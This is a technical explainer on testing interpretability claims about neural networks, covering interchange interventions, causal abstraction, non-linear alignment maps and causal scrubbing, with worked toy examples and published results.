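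Measuring how unusual the altered activation is did not reveal the problem. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures typically rated swaps that relied on a planted pathway as less unusual than genuine successes. Liu and Chen got better results by holding each neuron in later layers within the range it has when the model normally gives the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This worked well when single neurons left their normal ranges, but often failed when only the combination of their values was unusual.

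In GPT-2, they also tried penalising DAS for pushing later activations away from normal values. This cut the share of pronoun successes that came mainly through the visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they kept the penalty and barred DAS from the directions that actually carried the information, most of the remaining successes still came through planted pathways.

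In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges, with one exception. When Liu and Chen excluded the direction that DAS had originally found in Qwen2.5-7B and the strongest directions of variation, about 30% of its successes on the verb task showed signs of a hidden pathway. Standard interventions on these tasks therefore seem to rarely rely on hidden pathways, but this evidence covers only pathways that the detector can pick up. The detector caught 80–94% of the successes that relied on planted pathways when these pushed neurons out of their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range.

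### Adding a route

A plain interchange intervention changes a node's value for every component that receives it, so a researcher can use it to claim that the node carries a sum, but not that the sum affects the output through only one path.

Suppose the sum S = x + y feeds two components, C and D. C adds z to S, D doubles S, and the output is C + D. The reference input is again (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual is (4, 5, 6), so S is 3 on the first and 9 on the second.

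| What changes | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| S, for both receivers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| C, set to its counterfactual value | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| S, through C only | 12 | 6 | 18 |

Swapping C doesn't isolate the route, because C's counterfactual value also includes the new z. The last row requires a recursive interchange intervention, in which the replacement value comes from a run that already contains a swap. The researcher first runs the network on the reference input with S set to 9 and records that C is 12. The researcher then runs the reference input again, setting C to 12 but leaving S alone, so D stays at 6.

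If S affected the output only through C, this would give the same output as swapping S for both receivers. It gives 18 instead of 30, so the claim is false. Geiger and colleagues define these interventions to any depth, with each level using values recorded at the previous level. A researcher can follow a quantity along a longer path by repeating the procedure and holding other components at their reference values. The version of path patching in the original study of the indirect object task is based on the same procedure, but here the researcher also predicts the output from what the path supposedly carries.

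### Testing whether a direction carries a lie

Interchange interventions can test safety claims such as "this direction carries whether the user is lying". The researcher first has to say what depends on whether the user is lying. Suppose a model challenges statements it classifies as lies and accepts the rest. If the claim is correct, copying the direction's value from a conversation with a liar into one with an honest user should make the model challenge the honest user's statement.

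The choice of counterfactuals matters here as much as it did for the three numbers. If the model starts discussing the other conversation's topic after a swap, the direction carries more than the lie. If a swap from a conversation with an honestly mistaken user has the same effect as one with a lying user, the direction may carry falsehood rather than lying. A swap from a conversation with a user who tells the truth but sounds nervous would test whether the direction carries tone. A high IIA on pairs that differ in all these ways would not show which difference the model uses.

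A related quantity is the confidence a model states in its answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions on Gemma 3 that affected stated confidence when applied at one token position but did not have the same effect at the next. The interventions shifted activations by similar amounts at both positions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. This similarity is good evidence that the effect was not just general disruption. It is weaker evidence against a hidden pathway, because Liu and Chen found that distance from normal activations is a poor guide to whether a swap used one.

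Even when IIA is high, the model may also store the same information elsewhere. The tested direction might control whether the model challenges a lie, while a copy in another component controls whether it reports the user. A test that measures only the challenges would miss the copy. An IIA of 95% also means that one swap in 20 failed, and those failures may all involve the same kind of lie. Finally, a claim that holds for single swaps may fail when several variables change at once.

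A low IIA doesn't rule out that the model represents the lie without using it in the behaviour being measured. In that case, a probe could detect the lie even if no swap had the predicted effect.

Finally, the score means little without a limit on how the search can map activations to variables. DAS allows only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used flexible non-linear maps instead and reached an IIA of 100% on the indirect object task, even with untrained language models whose weights were random.

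## Claims that a network implements an algorithm, stated as causal abstraction

An interchange intervention tests whether a site carries one quantity. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is broader, because it requires every variable of the algorithm to have a place in the network, and changing any combination of these variables in the network must have the same effects as changing them in the algorithm. Causal abstraction formalizes this claim. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network, and corresponding interventions have matching effects.

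### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small case in which every step can be checked. It is a version of the equality task from the previous section. There are four inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables:

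B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The network receives the same inputs as x₁ to x₄. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. Then p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and q does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer and the output are

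k₁ = max(0, p − q), k₂ = max(0, q − p), k₃ = p, k₄ = q

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

If exactly one pair matches, y is 0.01. Otherwise it is 0.

The alignment map translates the network's state into the algorithm's:

| Variable | Neurons | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ | h₁ and h₂ | (0, 0) becomes 1; (1, 0) and (0, 1) become 0 |
| B₂ | h₃ and h₄ | The same |
| C | y | 0 becomes 1; 0.01 becomes 0 |

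The inputs translate as themselves, and the map ignores the second hidden layer.

On the reference input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so y is 0.01 and C is 0. Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 and 1, their values on an input whose first pair is (0, 1), makes both p and q equal 1 and lowers y to 0. The network's state then translates to B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and C = 1. The intervention itself translates to "set B₁ to 0", and running the algorithm with B₁ at 0 also gives B₂ = 0 and C = 1. The result is therefore the same whether translation comes before or after the intervention.

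Causal abstraction requires this agreement for every intervention that the map covers. Here there are 16 possible inputs, and at each of the two sites a researcher can do nothing or insert one of three values, which makes 256 cases. All of them agree because the later layers use only p and q. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, presents a larger network for the same task with three possible shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a reference input with one counterfactual input, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. The paper supplies code that checks the match.

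### The general definition

In general, the requirement is

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

where τ is the alignment map, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Every state of the algorithm must be the translation of some state of the network. This is stricter than a perfect IIA, which requires only the outputs to match.

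The main definitions come from a 2019 paper by Beckers and Halpern. As Sutter and colleagues restate them, an abstraction is "strong" if it covers every possible intervention on the algorithm. A strong abstraction is also "constructive" if each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons and no two sets overlap. The map above is constructive.

Geiger and colleagues show that any such map combines three kinds of simplification: dropping variables, as the map above drops the second hidden layer; merging variables, as it merges h₁ and h₂; and merging values, as it treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike. Combining these simplifications does not always produce an abstraction. If the map translated every value of h₁ and h₂ to 1, the algorithm could not determine whether C should be 0 or 1.

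No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1, so the table does not translate that case. A researcher might extend the table with the natural rule that equal values mean a match. But if the second pair also matches, setting both neurons to 1 makes p equal to 2 and y equal to 0.02, so the network's output means that the relations differ, while the algorithm predicts that they are the same. The claim that the network runs this algorithm is therefore true for activations that inputs can produce and false for some others. Sutter and colleagues call such a claim "input-restricted", and researchers usually test claims of this kind.

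Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of distance between states, a distribution of interventions and a way to summarise the distances. Suppose a network adds whole numbers, the algorithm can only add multiples of 10, and the map rounds each number down to a multiple of 10. For 17 + 25, the network's 42 translates to 40, but the algorithm gets 10 + 20 = 30. The average gap is 4.5 and the largest is 10. IIA is another special case, in which the distance depends only on whether the outputs agree.

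### From replaced values to transformed mechanisms

In most trained networks, a variable like B₁ does not have a separate set of neurons. A distributed abstraction therefore first changes the coordinates in each layer, for example with the rotation that distributed alignment search learns, and then assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of the new coordinates. The change is reversible, so it loses no information about the network.

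Unlike replacing a neuron's value with a constant, setting one of these coordinates requires the layer to compute its activation as usual, so that the researcher can overwrite one part and keep the rest. Older theories of abstraction allowed only interventions that completely replace a mechanism, the function that computes a variable. Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that turn the old mechanism into a new one.

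Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with digits. Suppose an intervention changes a mechanism by setting the tens digit of its output to 7. Where the old mechanism gave 342, the new one gives 372, and where the old one gave 518, the new one gives 578. Interventions like this behave as if each digit were a separate variable. Setting two different digits has the same result in either order, and setting the same digit twice leaves only the second value. Geiger and colleagues require the interventions in an abstraction to obey these two rules, because a set of interventions that obeys them can represent setting variables.

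For any one input, a researcher could get the same result by replacing the whole activation with a suitable constant. The wider theory adds a single operation that applies to every input and that the researcher can match to a single value of a variable in the algorithm.

Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour, also transforms the old mechanism. But adding the vector twice moves the activation twice as far, so steering breaks the second rule and does not by itself behave like setting a variable.

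### Other methods as special cases

Geiger and colleagues argue that many methods are special cases of causal abstraction, including ablation, path patching, mediation analysis, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and steering. They support this by constructing a very small high-level model for each method.

For ablation, the high-level model has three variables: the input, a switch and the output. The output is the network's normal output when the switch is off, and the degraded behaviour the researcher expects when it is on. Turning on the switch corresponds to performing the ablation, so the high-level model is an abstraction of the network if the researcher's prediction is right. A circuit test has the same form, except that turning on the switch corresponds to cutting every connection outside the circuit, and the researcher expects the behaviour to persist.

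Causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with any other that an explanation treats as equivalent, also fits this form. The explanation is a high-level model, but the researcher uses it only to choose the swaps and never intervenes on it. The three-variable model records only whether the behaviour survived the swaps, so two quite different explanations that both pass have the same three-variable model.

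Mediation analysis treats the model as a chain from the input through a component to the output. If the input has no other route to the output, the component carries the whole effect of changing one input to another. But a component can carry the whole effect for one pair of inputs and only part of it for another, so carrying the whole effect for one pair does not show that the input has no other route.

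Path patching requires nested interchange interventions. In the earlier network of three layers that each add double what they read to the stream, cutting edges could not remove only the path through all three layers, but nested runs can. With the input at 1, the researcher sets the first layer's output to 0 and records that the second layer now gives 2. In a fresh run with only the second layer's output set to 2, the third layer gives 10. In a final run with only the third layer's output set to 10, the network's output is 1 + 2 + 6 + 10 = 19, which matches the result of path patching.

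So causal abstraction is at least as expressive as these methods, in the sense that it can express their hypotheses. But this shows little about how strong any given hypothesis is. The model with a switch is just a prediction about one experiment, and a researcher could write almost any prediction this way. Geiger and colleagues note that ablation tests whether a network uses a concept but doesn't describe how. Rewriting an ablation result as an abstraction doesn't change that, and it provides no evidence for a richer algorithm such as the one with B₁ and B₂.

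### Several algorithms for one network

Even a perfect match with a richer algorithm doesn't rule out other algorithms. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with several of the network's subspaces. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes this as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

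The small network above is an example. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second algorithm for the same task:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = the right answer, computed directly from all four inputs

C = D₂

The two algorithms contain the same information, because D₁ is B₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. But the first algorithm uses whether the first pair matches to compute its answer, while the second computes this and never uses it.

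Both algorithms are abstractions of the network. For the second, the researcher uses the direction 0.99k₁ + k₃ in the second hidden layer. Its value is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 or 1.99 if it doesn't, so it carries D₁. Swapping along this direction changes k₁ by 0.99 for every change of 1 in k₃. These changes cancel in y, so the answer never changes, which is what should happen under the second algorithm. The output depends on the combination k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄, which carries D₂. The two directions are at right angles, so a rotation is enough to separate them. By symmetry, the network also fits a third algorithm, which computes whether the second pair matches and never uses the result.

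The three claims don't contradict each other, since each is true of the sites to which its map assigns the variables. But someone who heard only the second might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use whether the first pair matches. This is wrong because changing that value in the first hidden layer changes the answer.

### Any algorithm for a network that solves the task

Sutter and colleagues prove a much stronger result for maps that can be any reversible function. It has five assumptions:

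1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network prefer it outright.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network already gives the right answer on every input.

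Given these, any algorithm for the task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Because no two inputs share an activation, the map can recode each activation so that every coordinate identifies the input. Suppose the reference input is number 5 and the counterfactual input is number 12. With three coordinates, their activations might become (5, 5, 5) and (12, 12, 12). If the first coordinate is supposed to carry some variable, swapping it gives (12, 5, 5), which no input produces. This mixture is enough to determine what the algorithm would answer on input 5 with the variable set to its value on input 12. The map in effect looks up that answer and sends the mixture back to an unused activation for which the network gives it. There are always enough unused activations because a small enough change to an activation never changes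 the network's preferred answer.

The small network above violates the second assumption because it treats (0, 0) and (1, 1) alike. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without rounding error, a transformer with random weights satisfies this assumption with probability 1. The fifth assumption limits the theorem to networks that solve the task, so the theorem alone doesn't show that every algorithm fits an untrained network.

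In their experiments, they replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and trained it in the same way. For the equality task, they used networks with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and it was over 80% even for networks with random weights.

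The indirect object task gave the clearest result. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the 160 and 410 million parameter models learned the task, but models of every size reached an IIA of 100% with random weights. The fully trained 31 and 70 million parameter models scored lower than their untrained versions, perhaps because late training made the information in their activations harder to access.

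An untrained model can get a perfect score even though it gives wrong answers when nobody intervenes. Judging from the proof, this can happen because swapping a coordinate between two different prompts creates a mixture that the model never produces by itself, even if both prompts have the names in the same order. The map can send this mixture to an activation that gives the right answer, and the score counts that as a success.

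The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. For example, one algorithm for the equality task copies the first object into a variable, then computes the answer from it and the other inputs. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map tested. Sutter and colleagues found that the activations seemed to identify the first object, so they suspect that their map wasn't flexible enough.

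### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. A rotation applies the same rule to all activations, so it can't send each mixture wherever the algorithm requires. The claim can then fail, as it did in the Pythia experiments. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the indirect object task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step. The linear map's IIA rose roughly along with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained.

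Restricting the search to linear maps restores a good deal of content to the claim, but it also changes the claim. The researcher now claims that the network runs the algorithm *and* encodes its variables linearly, and a low score doesn't show which part is wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store sequences non-linearly, so a linear search could miss an algorithm that such a network uses. Other well-known examples are less of a problem. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle.

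Even linear maps may perform part of the computation themselves, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task. Restricting the maps to linear ones also doesn't make the algorithm unique, because rotations were enough for all three algorithms in the small network.

One could instead allow non-linear maps and report how complex they have to be. In the Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, so the model needed less complex maps as it learned. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same debate about probes, which can learn a task by themselves if they are powerful enough. There is no principled limit on how complex a map can be. A practical compromise is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and see how much of the score remains.

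Testing the map on new cases is a better safeguard. The map in the proof is a lookup table for known inputs, so we have no reason to expect it to work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on different names, IIA was low. Makelov and colleagues found a single linear direction for a similar variable in GPT-2, and it worked on new names, objects and sentence templates. But the new cases have to differ from the training cases in something that the map could have memorised. The non-linear maps did well on ordinary held-out prompts, which used the same names as the training prompts.

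Requiring activations to look normal after a swap helps less against the theorem, because the map can use any unused activation that gives the required answer. If some input already produces that answer outright, there are unused activations arbitrarily close to that input's normal activation, and at a single layer the map can use those.

### Tying the map to representation

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the problem to an old debate in philosophy about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Early accounts required only that some mapping match the system's states to the program's states. Critics replied that almost any system would then run almost any program. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter requirement that the system divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this requirement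 precise, but this leaves open which mappings to allow.

They argue that the answer depends on what counts as a representation. On many philosophical accounts, an internal state represents something because of its causal role, including what produces it and what it affects. If the rules about maps were loose, far too many things would count as representations. They suggest studying the question through generalization and prediction, which fits the failure on new names.

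The claim would rule out many maps, including the one in the theorem, if a researcher also required that the second pair have no causal effect on a site for B₁. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ meet this requirement because they respond only to the first pair. In the theorem, the coordinate for B₁ identifies the whole input, so it also changes when only the second pair does.

But this is hard to apply to a language model. The order of two names depends on much of the prompt, and most activations respond at least slightly to everything before them. The researcher has to decide how much unrelated information a site may carry before it stops representing the variable. Without a stated limit, the appeal to representation explains why the theorem's map looks wrong but provides no test for other maps.

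### Comparing interpretations without naming them

Sun and Toneva avoid the choice of a single algorithm by asking whether two models share an interpretation, whatever it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same model than to those of a variant of the other model. Each round makes this comparison once for each model:

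score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which the variant of the same model was closer. If this happens half the time, the activations don't distinguish the models and the score is 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

The method was tested on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test covered six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. All the variants were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone could hardly distinguish them. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01.

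On the indirect object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. There were exceptions, such as a higher score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

These claims have content, because they came out false where the algorithms were known to differ. But the method needs a restriction on maps. If any reversible map were allowed, all algorithms for a task would fit the same networks under Sutter and colleagues' assumptions, and so would count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva get different scores because they measure how well a *linear* function can turn one model's activations into the other's. They also need to know each model's circuit to make the variants, so a mistake about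 the circuit would carry over into the score.

Sun and Toneva hope that researchers will be able to interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one with a high score. Their results support this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the indirect object task. But a high score doesn't identify which interpretation the models share. Two copies of the small equality network would match under all three of its algorithms, including the two in which one comparison seems not to affect the answer.

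## When tests of the same explanation disagree

No one can check every intervention that causal abstraction covers in a language model, so researchers use tests that take less computation. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The interchange test from the last two sections swaps components between inputs and compares the network's output with the explanation's. Causal scrubbing makes every swap that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and compares the resulting behaviour with the network's normal behaviour. The test for locally consistent abstractions checks an explanation one step at a time.

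### Causal scrubbing

A path-patching hypothesis lists the routes that matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) adds a claim about what each component on those routes represents. A component that supposedly doesn't matter can then take its value from any input, while one that supposedly represents some quantity can take its value only from inputs on which that quantity is the same.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. Under the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two checks. Another component, C, also feeds D but doesn't matter. With (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, one run might go like this:

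1. The answer is "yes", so the algorithm draws another input with the answer "yes", such as (1, 8, 2), and sets out to compute D for it.
2. On (1, 8, 2) the first number is too small, so A can use any input with a small first number, such as (2, 9, 4). The second number is large enough, so B can use any input with a large second number, such as (0, 5, 1).
3. A should need only the first number, so it keeps the 2 and gets the other two numbers from a random input. B keeps the 5 in the same way.
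4. C gets its value from yet another random input.
5. The network computes D and its output from these pieces.

If the explanation is right, the network should still answer "yes" even though none of the numbers in the reference input remain. The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the average loss with the network's normal average loss. The researcher uses the explanation only to choose the swaps and leaves its output out of the comparison.

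Scrubbing is more demanding than an ordinary circuit test because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, it also intervenes on the connections inside the circuit. Redwood Research tried it on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Earlier work suggested that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. On a scale where 100% is the normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, this account scored 88% when it included details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included details for the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. Testing the version with both sets of details meant combining up to 51 inputs in one run.

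The standard account of induction heads scored 35% on text where induction tends to help. The score rose to 86% after Redwood Research revised the account to let the heads match three tokens in a row and use more information from the first layer. These changes resembled the refinements that path patching had suggested.

It isn't clear how good these scores are. One of the developers later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." An explanation that scores 72% could be mostly right or miss something essential. According to a later comment, Redwood Research gave up interpretability work within months, partly because of these results.

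Scrubbing remains a hard standard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits easier to understand, but even these circuits fall short of the standard. If a neuron supposedly shows only whether a variable holds a string, then every activation that means "yes" should work equally well. To test this, the researchers limited each component to two values, and performance held up on some tasks but not all. Replacing components considered irrelevant with values from random text also hurt performance much more than replacing them with their mean.

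### Checking one step at a time

The test for locally consistent abstractions uses an explicit alignment map, τ. For each component B in the explanation, it requires

τ(f(a)) = g(τ(a))

where a stands for the activations that B receives, f is what the network computes from them, and g is the corresponding step of the explanation. As in causal abstraction, the order of translating and computing shouldn't matter, but here the requirement covers only a single step. *Research agenda*, which sets out the framework behind this test, applies the same condition to any computation that proceeds in steps.

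Suppose a network adds x and y, then adds z, and outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The explanation tracks only whether each number is odd or even. With x = 3 and y = 4, the network gets 7, which translates to "odd", and the explanation also gives "odd" for an odd number plus an even one. The researcher then checks the second step separately. With 7 and z = 2, the network gets 9 and outputs 1, which matches the explanation's output.

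An algorithm can search for a map that works, so the researcher doesn't have to specify one in advance. But the map has to leave the output unchanged. Otherwise it could translate every output to the same value, and an empty explanation would pass the test.

The other two tests check the output, where small errors may have grown. Suppose a network uses 64-bit numbers to simulate a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the explanation is the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step of the explanation is almost exactly right, so the local error is small. But over a long simulation, the rounding errors grow until the two outputs are very different, and the explanation fails both output tests.

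### Four explanations that divide the tests

An exact causal abstraction passes both the interchange test and the local test. Apart from that, passing one of the three tests seems to guarantee nothing about the others:

| Explanation | Interchange test | Causal scrubbing | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variable stores all it receives | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Includes an invented step that never affects the output | Passes | Passes | Fails |
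| Names only one of two duplicate mechanisms | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Gives false roles to five voting components | Passes if only one is swapped at a time | Fails | Fails |

The first explanation has a variable for every component, and each variable stores everything that reaches it. Two different inputs never count as equivalent, so scrubbing has nothing to swap and the network's performance can't change. But the explanation doesn't compute anything. If the network adds 2 and 3, the explanation outputs the pair (2, 3) instead of 5, so it fails the tests that compare its output with the network's.

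A complete copy of the network would pass all three tests but be useless as an explanation. *Research agenda* therefore also calls for the smallest abstraction that still predicts what the researcher cares about.

An example of the second case is a network that outputs its input x. One component, k, records whether x is odd, and the output component multiplies k by 0. The explanation is right about the output but wrongly says that k records whether x is a multiple of 3. Swapping k's value never changes the output, so the explanation passes both output-based tests despite this mistake. It fails the local test because k has the same value for 3 and 5, and no map can send that one value to the two different values the explanation assigns them.

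In the third case, two components each double the input, and the network outputs their average. The explanation includes only the first component and equates the output with its value. If both activations come from the same input, they are equal, and the explanation passes the local test. It fails the interchange test. With 1 as the reference input and 5 as the counterfactual input, swapping the first component gives an output of (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, but under the explanation it should be 10. Scrubbing swaps the second component instead, which should leave the output at 2 if the explanation is correct, but the output is again 6. The explanation would also fail the local test if the two activations came from different inputs, so the result of that test depends on how the researcher samples them.

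In the last case, five components each check whether x is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs "true" if at least three of these checks succeed. In the false explanation, two components check that x is at least 5, two check that x is at most 10, and one checks both limits. The explanation's output is "true" if at least four checks succeed, which gives the right answer for every x.

Swapping one component never changes the network's output, because the other four still agree. It never changes the explanation's output either, because at least four checks still succeed if x is between 5 and 10, and at most three succeed otherwise. The explanation therefore gets a perfect score on single swaps.

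Swapping two components at once reveals the error. The researcher sets x = 1 but gives the first two components the values they have when x = 7. Two of the five components in the network are now "true", so the output stays "false". In the explanation, the same swap makes four checks succeed, and the output becomes "true".

Scrubbing also swaps several components at once. Suppose the inputs 1, 7 and 18 are equally common. For x = 7, each of the first two components can take its value from 7 or 18, and each of the next two from 1 or 7. The network should always output "true" for this input, but with these swaps it does so only 11 times in 16. The local test rejects the explanation for a different reason. The first component is "false" for both 1 and 18, but the explanation says its values for those two inputs should differ.

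Early versions of the interchange test allowed only one swap at a time, but later versions allow several at once, so a researcher reading an older result should check which version it used.

### Gains that cancel losses

Researchers have tested the reliability of scrubbing on small artificial graphs whose correct explanations they knew. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried an explanation for each of the 24 possible orders. The explanation with the correct order had no error, and neither did the one that only swapped the first two digits. The error generally grew as an explanation got more of the partial sums wrong.

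But a false explanation can also get a perfect score. In one example, a network adds three digits and a fourth number that is either 1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2 more, so its answer is always off by 2. Under the false explanation, the fourth number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random. In half of the runs, the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which cancels the error. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error grows to 4. The average error is still 2, so scrubbing recovers 100% of the performance even though the fourth number always affects the output.

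The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a case in which a false explanation makes a network look far better than it is. The network is asked for the last bit of a hash that it can't compute, and the task is in easy mode half the time and hard mode the other half. A right answer scores 2 points in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, a wrong answer loses 1 point in easy mode and 20 in hard mode, and "I don't know" scores 0. The network guesses in easy mode and says "I don't know" in hard mode, so it averages 0.25 points.

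Under the false explanation, the network computes the right answer in hard mode. Scrubbing then treats a hard question whose answer is 1 as equivalent to an easy question on which the network guesses 1. If the network guesses 0 and 1 equally often, half of the hard questions now get the right answer from an easy question, and the average rises to about 2.6 points.

A score this far above normal would make a careful researcher suspicious. But if the explanation leaves out something useful elsewhere, the surplus could offset that loss and bring the total close to 100%.

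In reply to the findings on artificial graphs, one of the developers said that scrubbing is best understood as a way to compute a hypothesis's prediction. If the explanation is right, making all the permitted swaps shouldn't change the average. A change is therefore evidence against the explanation, but a false explanation might also correctly predict no change. This defence is reasonable, but it makes a high score weaker evidence than the word "test" suggests.

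A stricter procedure looks for the permitted swaps that change the score most. In the addition example, always inserting 1 as the fourth number gives an average error of 3 instead of 2, which shows that the explanation is flawed. The appendix proposes a related check in which an adversary adds details to the explanation to see whether the score changes. This works for the guessing game, because if the adversary adds that the mode matters, scrubbing can no longer mix easy and hard questions, and the score falls back to 0.25. But it doesn't work for the addition example, where the average error is 2 whether or not the explanation includes the fourth number.

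Comparing outputs input by input, as path patching does, would also catch the addition example, because the swaps change the output by 1 on average. The developers preferred average loss because a researcher who compares every output also has to explain all the network's noise. Even an untrained network would need a detailed explanation, although it does nothing interesting.

A reader of the appendix objected that if a network computes sin x on data whose labels are all 0, scrubbing could change its output to cos x without changing the average squared error. The developers answered that a researcher who wants to know why the network computes sin x should measure how far the scrubbed output is from sin x. Another reply pointed out that matching outputs isn't enough either. If a network adds three components that compute sin x, sin x and −sin x, an explanation can name just one of the sin x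 components and still match every output, because the other two share one random input, as in path patching, and cancel.

### Stricter or more expressive

Scrubbing in effect turns the network into a tree, where each path has its own copy of the components along it. Some researchers think scrubbing is stricter than the other tests only in this respect, because its swaps can combine more inputs.

Suppose B copies the input x, and C receives both B and x and passes both on. The output component receives B's number directly and two more numbers from C. It outputs 1 if B's number is odd and 0 if it is even, except that it outputs 0 whenever all three numbers differ. According to the explanation, the output depends only on whether x is odd or even. Ordinary swaps of B and C never produce three different numbers. If C comes from another input, its two numbers are the same; otherwise, one of them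 matches B's number. The explanation therefore passes the interchange test. In scrubbing, C has its own copy of B, so the output component can receive 3 directly and 7 and 5 through C. It then outputs 0 instead of 1, and the explanation fails.

Others, including people who have worked with scrubbing, think treeifying mainly makes the method more expressive. With two copies of B, a researcher can claim that C uses only whether B's number is odd, while the output component uses the exact number. Without the copies, the researcher has to claim that B represents the same thing for both.

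Both sides are right because they compare different things. Copying makes the test stricter for an explanation that researchers could already state, because it adds swaps that the explanation might fail. Copying also lets researchers state new explanations. It is less clear whether the extra strictness is useful, since in the example no actual input sends three different numbers to the output component.

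Copying is one of many ways to rewrite a graph. In causal scrubbing, a researcher may replace the network's graph with any other that gives the same results on the data. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, call this one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. At the extreme, a researcher could replace the whole network with a table of its outputs, and a claim about the table would no longer be about how the network works.

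An explanation can also be too coarse without any rewriting. Suppose a network compares two positive numbers, x and y, by comparing 1/x with 1/y. The one-step explanation "the network checks whether x is greater than y" passes perfectly, although it describes only the result correctly, not the method. Breaking the explanation into more steps helps, because scrubbing can then test each one. For example, an explanation that lists the steps of one sorting algorithm should fail on a network that uses another.

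### Choosing a test

The interchange test with simultaneous swaps is the most relevant for editing a model, because it measures what happens to the output after a change inside the network. Scrubbing is less informative here because it makes only the swaps that should leave behaviour unchanged. A good local score doesn't show that an edit will have the predicted effect several layers later.

None of the three tests has a proven advantage for predicting behaviour on new inputs. Stricter tests might select explanations that generalise better, but there is little evidence about this. Scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, so an explanation that names the wrong one will pass the test and then fail on inputs that contain only one of them.

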